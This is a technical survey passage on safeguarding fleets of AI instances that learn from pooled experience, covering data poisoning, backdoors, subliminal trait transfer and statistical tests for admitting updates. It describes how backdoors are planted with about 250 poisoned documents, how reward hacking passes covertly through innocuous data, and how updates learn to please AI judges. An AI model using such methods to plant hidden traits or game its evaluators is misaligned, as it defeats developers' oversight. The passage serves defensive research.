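If instances send their experience to a central learner, an attacker can hide bad examples in it, an attack called *data poisoning*. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger amounts of clean data dilute such examples, as one might expect in a large fleet. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents designed to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

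The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and their share of the data made little difference.

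Percentages are a poor way to state how much bad data a pool can tolerate. A fleet that grows tenfold collects ten times as much clean data, but an attacker may not need any more bad examples than before. Limiting the number of examples from each contributor addresses this more directly, provided one person can't register as many contributors. Ordinary tests won't reliably reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and in theory a backdoor can be undetectable. Poisoned entries in a shared memory are a related problem, and they can affect instances without any training.

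### Inspecting contributions that nobody may see

Inspection also conflicts with privacy, because changes in weights can reveal the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple language model whose update shows exactly which words a user has typed. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by revealing only the total of all contributions to the server.

One version of secure aggregation uses two servers. To contribute 0.10, a robot picks a random number, say 7.43, and sends it to the first server. It sends the difference, −7.33, to the second. Each server adds up what it receives from all the robots, and adding the two totals gives the correct sum. Unless the servers collude, neither learns any robot's value, so neither can sort the contributions, clip them, or detect that one of them is 50. As *OPA* (2024) points out, a malicious participant can encrypt bad values as easily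 as good ones.

An instance can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that its hidden contribution obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the instance first sends a *commitment* to each number in its contribution, which fixes the number without disclosing it. It then proves that the committed numbers lie within the allowed range and that their norm is close to the required value. The server can reject any contribution whose proof fails. *PRECAD* (2021) adds a similar check to the two-server method, and the servers learn only whether the instance clipped its contribution properly.

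These proofs are useful because many known attacks depend on very large contributions. *PINE* (2023) cites work showing that a limit on the norm works against a large family of realistic attacks. However, the proofs can be large. In *RoFL* (2021), a contribution of 262,000 weights takes up 75 MB with its proof, 72 times as much as it would unprotected. A simpler proof, which limits each weight separately, takes 51 MB. If the 75 MB grew in proportion to the number of weights, a policy with a billion weights would need nearly 290 GB per instance in every round.

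Proofs that use fewer resources can be less exact. *Armadillo* (2025) explains that an approximate proof reliably catches values above a limit higher than the intended one, but may pass values between the two, so it can't be used alone. RoFL's settings are based on the assumption that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the weights over the limit.

Even an exact proof establishes only the size of a contribution, not that the instance trained on real experience or that the change is harmless. SLVR goes further by having participants jointly compute how accurate each contribution is on other participants' data, without revealing the contribution. That should catch a contribution that makes the policy worse in ordinary use, but it could also penalise the robots on wet floors, and it would miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test data. One participant could also contribute many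 times under different names. To address this, *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests an anonymous signature that shows when two submissions come from the same source.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, unlike the bad data discussed so far, which contained something bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists and becomes much more likely to choose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

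Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that applies when the teacher and student models share the same starting weights. A small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore makes the student more like the teacher in general, even if the numbers contain no hidden message about cats.

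Teachers can also pass on more serious traits this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from control teachers. In another experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its numbers contained no names or French, but a student trained on them answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names.

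However, the students in the chess experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the numbers alone. Dubiński and colleagues also found an effect with ordinary text. A student trained on 11,000 answers to everyday questions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, improved its letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%.

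Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models built on the same base model but not between models built on different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was usually weak. With copies of one small model, the student developed a stronger preference than any control student in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, this happened in only 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

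Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. The rate before training was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues later observed transfer while training all the weights, so the effect can't be purely a by-product of LoRA. The dependence on context is still a reason to test a policy under the same instructions it had in training.

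Instances in a fleet are copies of one model, and traits transfer most strongly between such copies. An exact copy has no new trait to pass on, so the risk comes from instances that have changed, perhaps because of a customer's instructions, a local memory or a faulty earlier version. In the original experiment, a few sentences of instructions were enough to create the teacher. A developer who trains a coding agent on code that its own instances wrote for thousands of customers faces a similar risk, although mixing the customers' code would probably weaken any one customer's influence. These experiments all used language models, so they don't establish whether a robot's recorded movements can carry a trait in the same way.

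Filtering is still worth doing because it removes openly harmful examples, but a pool that looks clean doesn't show that the resulting policy will be safe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that a deliberate version of the effect survived 11 defences that work on the data, and they recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training. Kim and Choi show in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a trait can also pass through the scores an AI judge gives during reinforcement learning, so developers need to check the models that grade their data as well as those that write it.

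Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a way to look for an unknown trait in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They train the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting changes in weights. Each task changes the weights differently, but the trait should change them in much the same way every time. If Δ̄ is the mean change and S measures how the changes vary around it, the direction

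S⁻¹Δ̄

gives most weight to whatever is consistent. The team found this direction from nine datasets and subtracted it from a model trained on a tenth. The animal preference went away with almost no loss of skill at the task. Moving the weights a long way along the same line instead made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could help an auditor identify a trait they hadn't thought to test for.

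Egan and colleagues call the method a screening procedure because it always returns some direction, even when no harmful trait exists. They tested it on animal preferences in one model and left backdoors for future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead describes a method that searches for a written prompt reflecting the trait hidden in a dataset. An auditor could use either method to decide what to test next, but a clean result wouldn't prove the data is safe.

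### Tracing and removing a contribution

Some bad contributions will get through, so a developer needs *provenance records*, which link each update to the contributions that went into it. For each contribution, the record should include the instance, the policy version it was running and the time. For text, it should also include which model wrote it and under what instructions, because through subliminal learning a model can pick up traits of the model that wrote its training text, even when the text looks harmless.

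Checking each instance's contributions again conflicts with privacy. McMahan and colleagues recommend discarding contributions once the server has applied them, and note that instances could send them anonymously, since averaging doesn't require knowing where they came from. This protects users well but leaves an investigator almost nothing to examine.

Even good records only narrow the search for the cause of a fault. Suppose a fleet of cars starts braking too late in rain after an update to which 3,000 cars contributed. The records identify all 3,000, but the update has blended their contributions into one set of weights. The developer could check whether a particular car was responsible by repeating the training from the previous version without that car's contribution and comparing the results. This is expensive to do for many cars, and a fault may come from several contributions that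 are harmless separately. In *Who Owns What Robots Learn?* (2026), a guide to contracts for industrial robots, Stapp warns that there is no straightforward way to measure what one site contributed to a shared model, or to make the model unlearn it.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models for at least 1,700 more steps without any bad examples, and the backdoors faded slowly and at different rates, even though all had worked almost perfectly at the start. Subtracting a direction from the weights, as Egan and colleagues do, is quicker, but so far the only evidence for it comes from animal preferences.

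The surest way to remove a bad contributor's influence is to restore a snapshot from before its first contribution and retrain without its data. This requires the developer to have kept both the snapshot and the other instances' data. Some of that data may be unusable because it was collected under policies that the bad contribution had influenced, and the contribution's effects may not be visible in the recordings. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more data it affects.

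## Testing an updated policy against the current one

A developer can test a candidate policy by running it and the current policy on the same tasks, then releasing the candidate if it scores higher. However, a candidate can score higher by luck, and this is more likely to happen at least once if the developer tries a new candidate every few hours.

An *admission test* is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses fresh evidence to accept, reject or defer a candidate policy. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) designed one for robots that keep learning. They also measured how many good updates it blocks, because a test could keep out every bad update simply by accepting nothing.

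### The test step by step

The developer first freezes the candidate and commits to a list of tasks, a comparison policy for each task, the margins and the number of trials. The comparison policy is the current policy for the newest task and a stored earlier version, called a *reference policy*, for each older task.

The two policies then attempt each task from the same starting conditions, drawn fresh for this test. A pair of attempts counts as a win if only the candidate succeeds, a loss if only the comparison policy succeeds, and a tie otherwise. The candidate's gain on task j is

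gⱼ = E[S(π′) − S(bⱼ)],

where π′ is the candidate, bⱼ is the comparison policy, and S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This equals the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. The developer requires

g₀ ≥ η on the newest task, and gⱼ ≥ −ε on every older task.

If η and ε are both 0.05, the candidate's success rate must be at least 5 percentage points higher than the current policy's on the newest task and at most 5 points lower on each older one.

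A limited number of trials gives only a range for each gain. The test accepts the candidate if the lower end of every range meets its requirement, and rejects it if the upper end of any range falls short. Otherwise it defers, and the current policy stays in use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording deferrals separately from rejections, because a deferral may mean only that there were too few trials.

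A developer could include safety in the definition of success by counting an attempt as successful only if the robot finished the job and never pressed too hard on anything. But allowing the success rate to fall by 5 points would then be very lenient.

### How many trials it takes

Ma and Wu give an example with three comparisons, one on a new task and two on old ones. The margins are 5 points, and the developer accepts a 5% risk of ever admitting a candidate that breaks the requirements. If the update has no effect on the old tasks, so that every pair on them is a tie, how many ties does the developer need to see?

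A standard answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each difference lies between −1 and 1. The range extends on either side of the observed average by

r = √(2 ln(2m/α) / n),

where m is the number of comparisons, n is the number of pairs in each, and α is the risk allowed for this attempt, about 3% for the first one. Getting r down to 0.05 takes 4,229 pairs per comparison. With two policies and three comparisons, that comes to 25,374 trials. The formula is wasteful here because it gives the same range whether the policies never disagree or disagree half the time.

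Ma and Wu instead count wins and losses separately and use exact limits for each count, a textbook method. If the true rate of losses were 5%, the chance of seeing no loss in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. The developer needs this chance to be at most β = α/(4m), or about 0.25%. The 4 is there because each comparison uses an upper and a lower limit for both wins and losses. Solving (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β gives

n ≥ log β / log(1 − ε),

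which is 117 pairs per comparison, or 702 trials in all.

That figure assumes the candidate loses no pairs. If it loses one of the 117 and wins none, the test defers, and the developer would have needed 161 pairs to tolerate that loss. Proving an improvement is harder. With 117 pairs on the new task, the candidate has to win about a fifth of them and lose none. Cutting the permitted loss from 5 points to 0.1 raises the requirement for an unchanged task from 117 pairs to 5,976, which is why very rare harms need other methods.

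### The error budget over a year of updates

The 5% risk covers every attempt the developer will ever make. Ma and Wu divide it up by giving attempt t the share

αₜ = 6δ / (π²t²),

where δ is the total, here 0.05. The sum of 1/t² over all attempts is π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however long the fleet keeps learning. Rejected and deferred candidates use up their shares too.

For a system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's coding agent can, the requirements with three comparisons and an unchanged old task grow as follows:

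| Attempt | Time since start | Risk allowed for this attempt | Pairs needed, Hoeffding | Pairs needed, paired binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 1 in 33 | 4,229 | 117 |
| 10 | 2 days | 1 in 3,290 | 7,913 | 207 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 1 in 329,000 | 11,597 | 297 |
| 1,752 | 1 year | 1 in 101 million | 16,178 | 408 |

The number of trials required rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed risk. Even so, by the end of the year each update would take 2,448 trials, for a total of nearly 12,000 a day, which is more than AgiBot's 96 robots completed in their one-day run. A coding agent can run its trials on servers, which makes these numbers much more manageable. For both robots and coding agents, the number of old tasks to protect also grows as the fleet learns.

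As the budget shrinks, small improvements become the hardest to detect. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied a similar budget for AI systems that modify themselves. With at most 512 trials, their test had a 28.7% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.10 at a 5% risk level. At the risk level their schedule allows for the tenth attempt, the chance fell to 4.6%, and they calculate that no test with the same limits could exceed 14.6%. They also prove that if each test can gather only a bounded amount of evidence, the expected total number of accepted updates is finite.

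A developer who restarts the count gives up the original guarantee. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, suggest a more transparent version of the same idea. Their tests limit the errors within a moving window of recent updates, so the share of the error budget used by older updates becomes available again. They also suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic tests approving changes in between.

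### What the test accepted in simulation

Ma and Wu tried their test on a very simple simulated robot that pushes an object once towards a target. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object slides. The policy starts with two of them and meets the other eight one at a time, so 32 runs give 256 possible updates. At each update, the learner produces four candidates and picks one to test. At least one of the four met all the requirements in 233 of the 256 cases.

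They gave the same candidates to three versions of the test. One uses an "empirical Bernstein" interval, which narrows when results vary little.

| Trials allowed per update | Accepted, Hoeffding | Accepted, empirical Bernstein | Accepted, paired binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 195 | 229 |

None of the accepted updates broke the requirements. Ma and Wu could check this exactly by running every candidate on every possible starting condition, because each task had only 4,096 of them. The choice of formula alone decided whether the robot learned nothing or nearly everything. However, one of the four candidates always left the old tasks untouched, which is the easiest case for the paired test. A large network that uses the same weights for every task would probably produce more disagreements and need more trials.

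### The cost of rejecting good updates

In a real fleet, a blocked update also changes what comes next, because the next candidate starts from a less capable policy. Ma and Wu ran this closed loop with 2,000 trials per update:

| Method | Updates adopted | Final success over ten tasks | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Training on the new task only, no test | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 |
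| Training on new and old tasks, no test | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Paired test | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 |

The paired test missed 60.4% of the opportunities to adopt a good update. With *replay*, which means training on a mixture of new and old demonstrations, the policy learned far more without any test. Fifteen of the 256 replay updates broke the requirements, but only because they improved performance on the new task too little, and none damaged an old skill.

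The test missed so much because it had too few trials. After a run has accepted three updates, it has five old tasks to protect as well as the new one. Dividing 2,000 trials among six comparisons gives each one 166 pairs, but by the fourth attempt even an unchanged task needs 185. No run could therefore accept more than three of its eight updates. The 32 runs together accepted 95 of a possible 96, so the test rejected almost no updates on their merits.

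This is a good reason to set the trial budget with later updates in mind, but a weaker reason to skip the test, because replay had stored demonstrations of every task and the tasks were easy. Training on the new task alone, also without a test, ruined the policy. AgiBot's smallest fleets also got worse on real tasks after learning from their own successes.

The developer could also be less strict about gains than about losses. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs accepted at least one useless or harmful update when each test had a 5% error limit. A risk budget for the whole run lowered that share to between 0.15% and 0.20%, but at least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only mistakes were updates with no effect. In one setting, the risk budget also reduced the number of beneficial updates accepted per run from 5.36 to 5.03 and required about 20% more trials.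 An update that changes nothing matters little for a safety audit, so it makes sense to use most of the error budget for detecting losses.

Another option is to try to repair a suspicious update before rejecting it, as *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) does for agents that write their own skills. The method rejected 7.8% of proposed changes immediately and 12.0% in total, including those it failed to repair.

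### Why simulated trials can mislead

Trials in a simulator are easy to run, but a simulator that learned from data has its own errors. Ma and Wu demonstrated this with another pushing task, in which a push of strength a moves the object a distance of a − 0.35a², so hard pushes are less effective than gentle ones would suggest. They fitted a straight line to gentle pushes only and used it to choose the best push. For a target distance of 0.65, such a line gives a push of about 0.71, which actually moves the object about 0.53. That is about 0.12 short of the target, and the tolerance was 0.06.

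After 256 rounds of search, the simulated success rate of the chosen push was 40.8 percentage points too high. Drawing new simulated targets in every round did not reduce the gap, which was 41.9 points. When the true relationship was a straight line, both gaps were below half a point. Because new cases drawn from a wrong model are also wrong, Ma and Wu use a simulator to help choose which candidate to test but never count its results as evidence for admission.

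### Which earlier version to compare with

Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor lets small losses pile up, a problem known in drug trials as *bio-creep*. Feng and colleagues simulated this for a medical test whose developer keeps proposing slightly worse versions. Each proposal loses a little sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test detects) and gains less in specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), or the other way round. Over 200 rounds, about nine of these changes were approved when compared with the latest version, and both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72.

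Comparing only with the original policy prevents that decline but can miss a bigger one. Ma and Wu give the invented example of a policy whose success rate on some task rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last version passes because it is within 5 points of the original, even though the success rate has fallen 64 points from its peak. Feng and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind when simulated proposals alternately improved and deteriorated. Policies compared only with the original ended at about 0.75 on both measures, while those compared with every version approved so far ended at 0.80.

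Ma and Wu's solution is to make a candidate the new reference for an old task if the test accepts it and the lower end of its range on that task is at least zero. In the example, the version with a 0.90 success rate would become the reference, and the later version would have to stay above 0.85. This needs no extra trials, but it protects only improvements large enough for the test to confirm. A developer who discards an old reference to save storage also loses the protection it provided.

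Lonkar allows the reference to get slightly worse but makes the developer add up the losses. If replacement k of the reference may lose up to ρₖ, and a candidate may lose up to ε against the latest reference, the total loss since the beginning is at most

ε + Σₖ ρₖ.

With a 5-point margin and twelve monthly replacements that may each lose 1 point, the policy could end the year 17 points worse (5 + 12), though the developer would know this in advance. The sum is valid only if the task, its scoring and its conditions stay the same all year.

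### Reusing test cases

Reusing one test set for every update avoids the expense of fresh trials, but the developer learns something about that particular set from each result, even if the result is only "pass" or "fail".

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who exploits the reuse of test data. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes against the same 100 cases, kept going in the same direction after a pass, and learned only whether each change had passed. Each test had a 10% error limit, yet the procedure approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that a standard measure of accuracy had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

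Correcting for every model the developer might have submitted makes it safe to reuse a test set. But 50 yes-or-no answers can lead to about a million billion different models, and a plain correction for all of them is very strict. Feng, Pennello and their co-authors, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, found better corrections. When a test approves an update, their methods pass its share of the error budget on to later tests, and some also account for how similar successive models are. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial updates, the plain correction approved two on average and the new methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5.

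Systems that improve themselves often have no such protection. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. On new problems, 72–100% of those changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

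Some newer systems deal with part of the problem. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) compares old and new versions of an agent's written skills on a fresh batch of tasks, but doesn't adjust for the number of comparisons. *ReForge* (2026), in which a language model revises video-streaming software, sensibly compares each revision's score with the best earlier score on every network. But it tests the revision on the same 16 recorded episodes the revision was based on, changing only the random noise.

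Testing on fresh cases can also show that an apparent gain came from picking the best of several candidates. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of an image classifier from the current one and chose the version that did best on their development images, where it beat the current model by 0.43 points. In 25,000 draws from a separate pool of images, the chosen version won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so it did not pass the test.

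### Stopping a test early

Ma and Wu's test has a fixed size. The developer can't check the results after every pair and stop as soon as they look good, because each check would give the candidate another chance to pass by luck. The fixed size is inconvenient when the candidate is obviously better or obviously broken after 30 pairs.

A *sequential test* allows the developer to check the results at any time. The one in PACE works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when the candidate wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and ignores ties. If the candidate is no better than the current policy, it is no more likely to win than to lose, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The test accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight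 wins.

In an experiment with one large improvement hidden among useless changes, the sequential test accepted only the improvement. A fixed-size paired test did equally well, so the sequential test's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the right sample size beforehand. When the true improvement was only 18 points, the sequential test gained 14 of them.

The PACE test has two drawbacks for a fleet. Its 5% risk of false acceptance applies to each candidate separately, so 1,752 useless candidates in a year could produce up to 88 false acceptances on average. It also detects only improvement. An update that leaves performance on an old task unchanged produces only ties, which the test ignores, so the developer would need another test to show that the update preserved old skills.

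Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) handle both problems in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*. They had a language model propose eight new versions of its own instructions per round. To qualify, a version had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 points on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. Their method runs through the questions in random order, uses each of the current version's answers for all eight comparisons, and stops once there is enough evidence that a particular version qualifies or that none does. It divides its error budget between rounds by the same formula as Ma and Wu.

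In 384 replays of recorded rounds, the method needed only 19.4% of the possible scores on average and reached no wrong verdicts. Rules that checked each candidate on only 3 to 30 tasks of each kind accepted an unqualified version in 58–79% of replays. When Wang and colleagues ran the loop on a fixed evaluation budget, early stopping allowed 12 rounds instead of 4, and final accuracy on new mathematics problems was 92.4%, compared with 86.5% for full evaluation. Here the stricter test helped the system learn because it wasted less of the budget.

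The random order is essential. On another set of tests, a fixed order led to wrong verdicts 20.8% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the questions in the set, so a fleet developer would still have to show that those questions represent what the instances will encounter.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ma and Wu's guarantee covers only the tasks on the list. If the list omits carrying hot liquids, an update can ruin that skill and still pass every comparison. For some old behaviours, auditors could replace the trials with a proof that the update cannot change them.

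Both policies must also stay frozen during the test. If the fleet keeps receiving new weights, the developer would have to group any trials collected during ordinary operation by version number.

The pairs also have to be independent. If 117 pairs come from three kitchens, they may contain little more information than three pairs, because whatever is unusual about one kitchen affects all its trials. Lonkar recommends treating the user, session or site as the unit of sampling when cases are related in this way. With physical robots, one trial can also affect the next, for example by leaving the table slightly wet.

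Each trial also has to be scored correctly. Another AI model often judges the work of coding agents and chatbots, and an update may learn to please that judge. Lonkar simulated a judge that overrated the candidate's improvement by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a correction, the test accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series of ten candidates. Checking the judge against a more reliable procedure on separate cases reduced this to zero. However, with 5,000 cases for testing candidates and 5,000 for checking the judge, the corrected test accepted only 65.7% of the good candidates. It needed 20,000 of each to accept them all.

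Finally, conditions in use must match those in the test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual way of controlling errors over many updates works only if the data distribution stays the same. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that an update can itself shift the distribution. If a coding agent gets better at large changes, its users will start asking for larger ones, and a test on last month's requests won't include them.

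## Testing on recorded and simulated use

Fresh trials are slow, and they put an untested policy in control of real robots or conversations. A fleet has already recorded a huge number of situations from ordinary use, and a developer can test a candidate policy on these records before deploying it. The records are more realistic than most prepared tests, but they only show the results of the current policy's actions, and the candidate might have acted differently.

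### Running a candidate silently

In *silent running*, or shadow mode, the candidate receives the same live observations as the current policy and proposes an action each time, but only the current policy's action takes effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for policies that control communication networks, and gives a simple score for each moment:

risk difference = Ĉ(o, a′) − Ĉ(o, a),

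where o is the observation, a′ is the candidate's proposal, a is the action actually taken, and Ĉ is a model that predicts the cost of an action. A positive score means that the candidate's proposal looks riskier. The developer keeps the candidate silent until the score is stable across different conditions, including equipment failures. The result is only as good as Ĉ, since nobody observes what a′ would have done.

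Live conditions expose some faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared silent running with tests in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) for upgrades to embodied agents' software. In each run of the experiment, silent running revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying, a timing problem that never appeared in the sandbox, and 17 cases of policy-related drift that the sandbox tests had missed.

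Silent running is much weaker at testing sequences of actions. Suppose a candidate driving policy would brake half a second too late. The current policy brakes on time, so the candidate's next proposal is for a car that has already slowed down. The log records half a second of disagreement followed by agreement, but not whether the candidate would have stopped before the crossing.

### Estimating performance from logged actions

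*Off-policy evaluation* uses one policy's records to estimate how well another would perform. The standard technique is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If π is the current policy and π′ the candidate, an episode with actions a₁, a₂, … gets the weight

w = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ | oₜ) / π(aₜ | oₜ),

and the estimate of the candidate's performance over n episodes is

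(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the result of episode i, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

A delivery robot has one decision to make at a doorway, whether to wait or enter immediately. The current policy waits 20% of the time and the candidate would wait 60% of the time, so each recorded wait gets a weight of 3 and each immediate entry a weight of 0.5. If waiting succeeded in 95% of recorded cases and entering in 85%, the developer can estimate the candidate's success rate without letting it act, as 0.2 × 3 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.91. The current policy's success rate is 0.87.

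The central condition is that the current policy must sometimes have taken every action the candidate might take. If the robot never waited, even ten times as many records would contain no information about waiting. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations and actions that the candidate would often reach but the records barely cover. When the condition fails, the formula tends to underestimate, because the missing actions contribute nothing to the sum. Underestimating success is cautious, but if R counts accidents, the candidate will look safer than it is.

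Many deployed policies always take the same action in the same situation, so their records don't show what would happen where a candidate policy would act differently. To get usable records, a developer has to let the current policy vary its actions a little and log the probability of each action. This variation may be unacceptable when the policy drives a car.

Long episodes can also make the estimate unreliable. If an episode has ten decisions, and the candidate was twice as likely as the current policy to take each recorded action, the episode's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so it counts as much as 1,024 episodes with a weight of 1. Suppose the current policy picks left or right at random and the candidate always goes left. The current policy will have gone left all ten times in only about one recorded episode in 1,024, and all the others get a weight of 0. A log of 1,000 episodes has a 38% chance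 of containing none of the useful ones. If it contains exactly one, the estimated success rate is 102% if that episode succeeded and 0% if it failed.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the "curse of horizon". Language models are an extreme case because the weight of a whole response is a product over all its tokens, as *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) points out. If the candidate were 1% more likely to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the weight would be about 145.

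Training software usually weights each token separately instead of multiplying the weights across the episode. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that these separate weights correct the choice made at each recorded point but not the events leading up to it, which still come from the old policy. The resulting error grows with the total difference between the old and new policies over the episode. That error may be tolerable for a small training step, but it makes the method a poor basis for a safety estimate.

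Li and colleagues reduce both problems by adding a limited number of targeted trials. They compare how often the candidate would visit each combination of situation and action, d, with how often the combined data contains it, q, and choose trials to minimise

Σ d²/q.

The sum equals 1 when the data matches the candidate's behaviour exactly. If the candidate would spend 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the data, that alone adds 10 to the sum. The method gave more accurate estimates than records alone in two simulated tasks and in driving scenarios built from Waymo's recordings. But it still requires running trials, which may be dangerous in exactly the situations the records don't cover.

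### Improving a policy with a guarantee

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used importance sampling to build an early form of admission test. The developer chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an error rate, such as 5%. The method uses a fifth of the records to find a promising candidate policy and the other four fifths to calculate a lower limit on its performance. It returns the candidate if this limit is at least the minimum, and "no solution found" otherwise.

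The strictest version makes no extra statistical assumptions. On a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, it found an improvement from 900 recorded episodes, or 400 with a precaution against overfitting. An approximate version, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, could find one from as few as 50. In the experiments, the methods wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

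The 5% limit applies to each update separately. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the risk over any number of updates was at most twice this limit, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to k times the limit for k updates. A fleet would therefore need a shrinking error budget like Ma and Wu's. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to driving, in which a candidate policy is adopted only when its lower limit exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

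In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) expect many learned policies to run on numerous separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, so a bad update could last a long time. This concern fits fleets well. Their method restricts updates by counting how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the current policy's probability for that action.

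For example, suppose the current policy at a junction waits 50% of the time, creeps forward 30% and drives on 20%. If the fleet has only four records of creeping forward and the threshold is 20 records, the new policy still creeps forward 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, it either waits or drives on, whichever is estimated to work better.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the result is unlikely to be much worse than the current policy, but the proof needs very high thresholds. Their main experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. By their formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence would take tens of millions of records of every move from every square. They tried thresholds from 5 to 100. These worked well almost everywhere, even in the average of the worst 1% of runs, but the evidence for them is experimental and the guarantee doesn't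 cover them.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, confirm that practitioners commonly choose the threshold by hand for this reason. Their method combines records of situations known to follow the same probabilities, which reduces the data needed by several orders of magnitude. For example, if a robot is known to slip equally often on several floors, its records from all of them can be combined. Most methods with a guarantee still require a finite list of situations, which a camera image doesn't provide. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extend the theory to neural networks by keeping each update close to the current policy, but their method learns by acting, so it doesn't replace a test on old records.

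In all this work, "safe" means only that average performance is unlikely to fall below a baseline. A robot could meet that standard and still occasionally injure someone.

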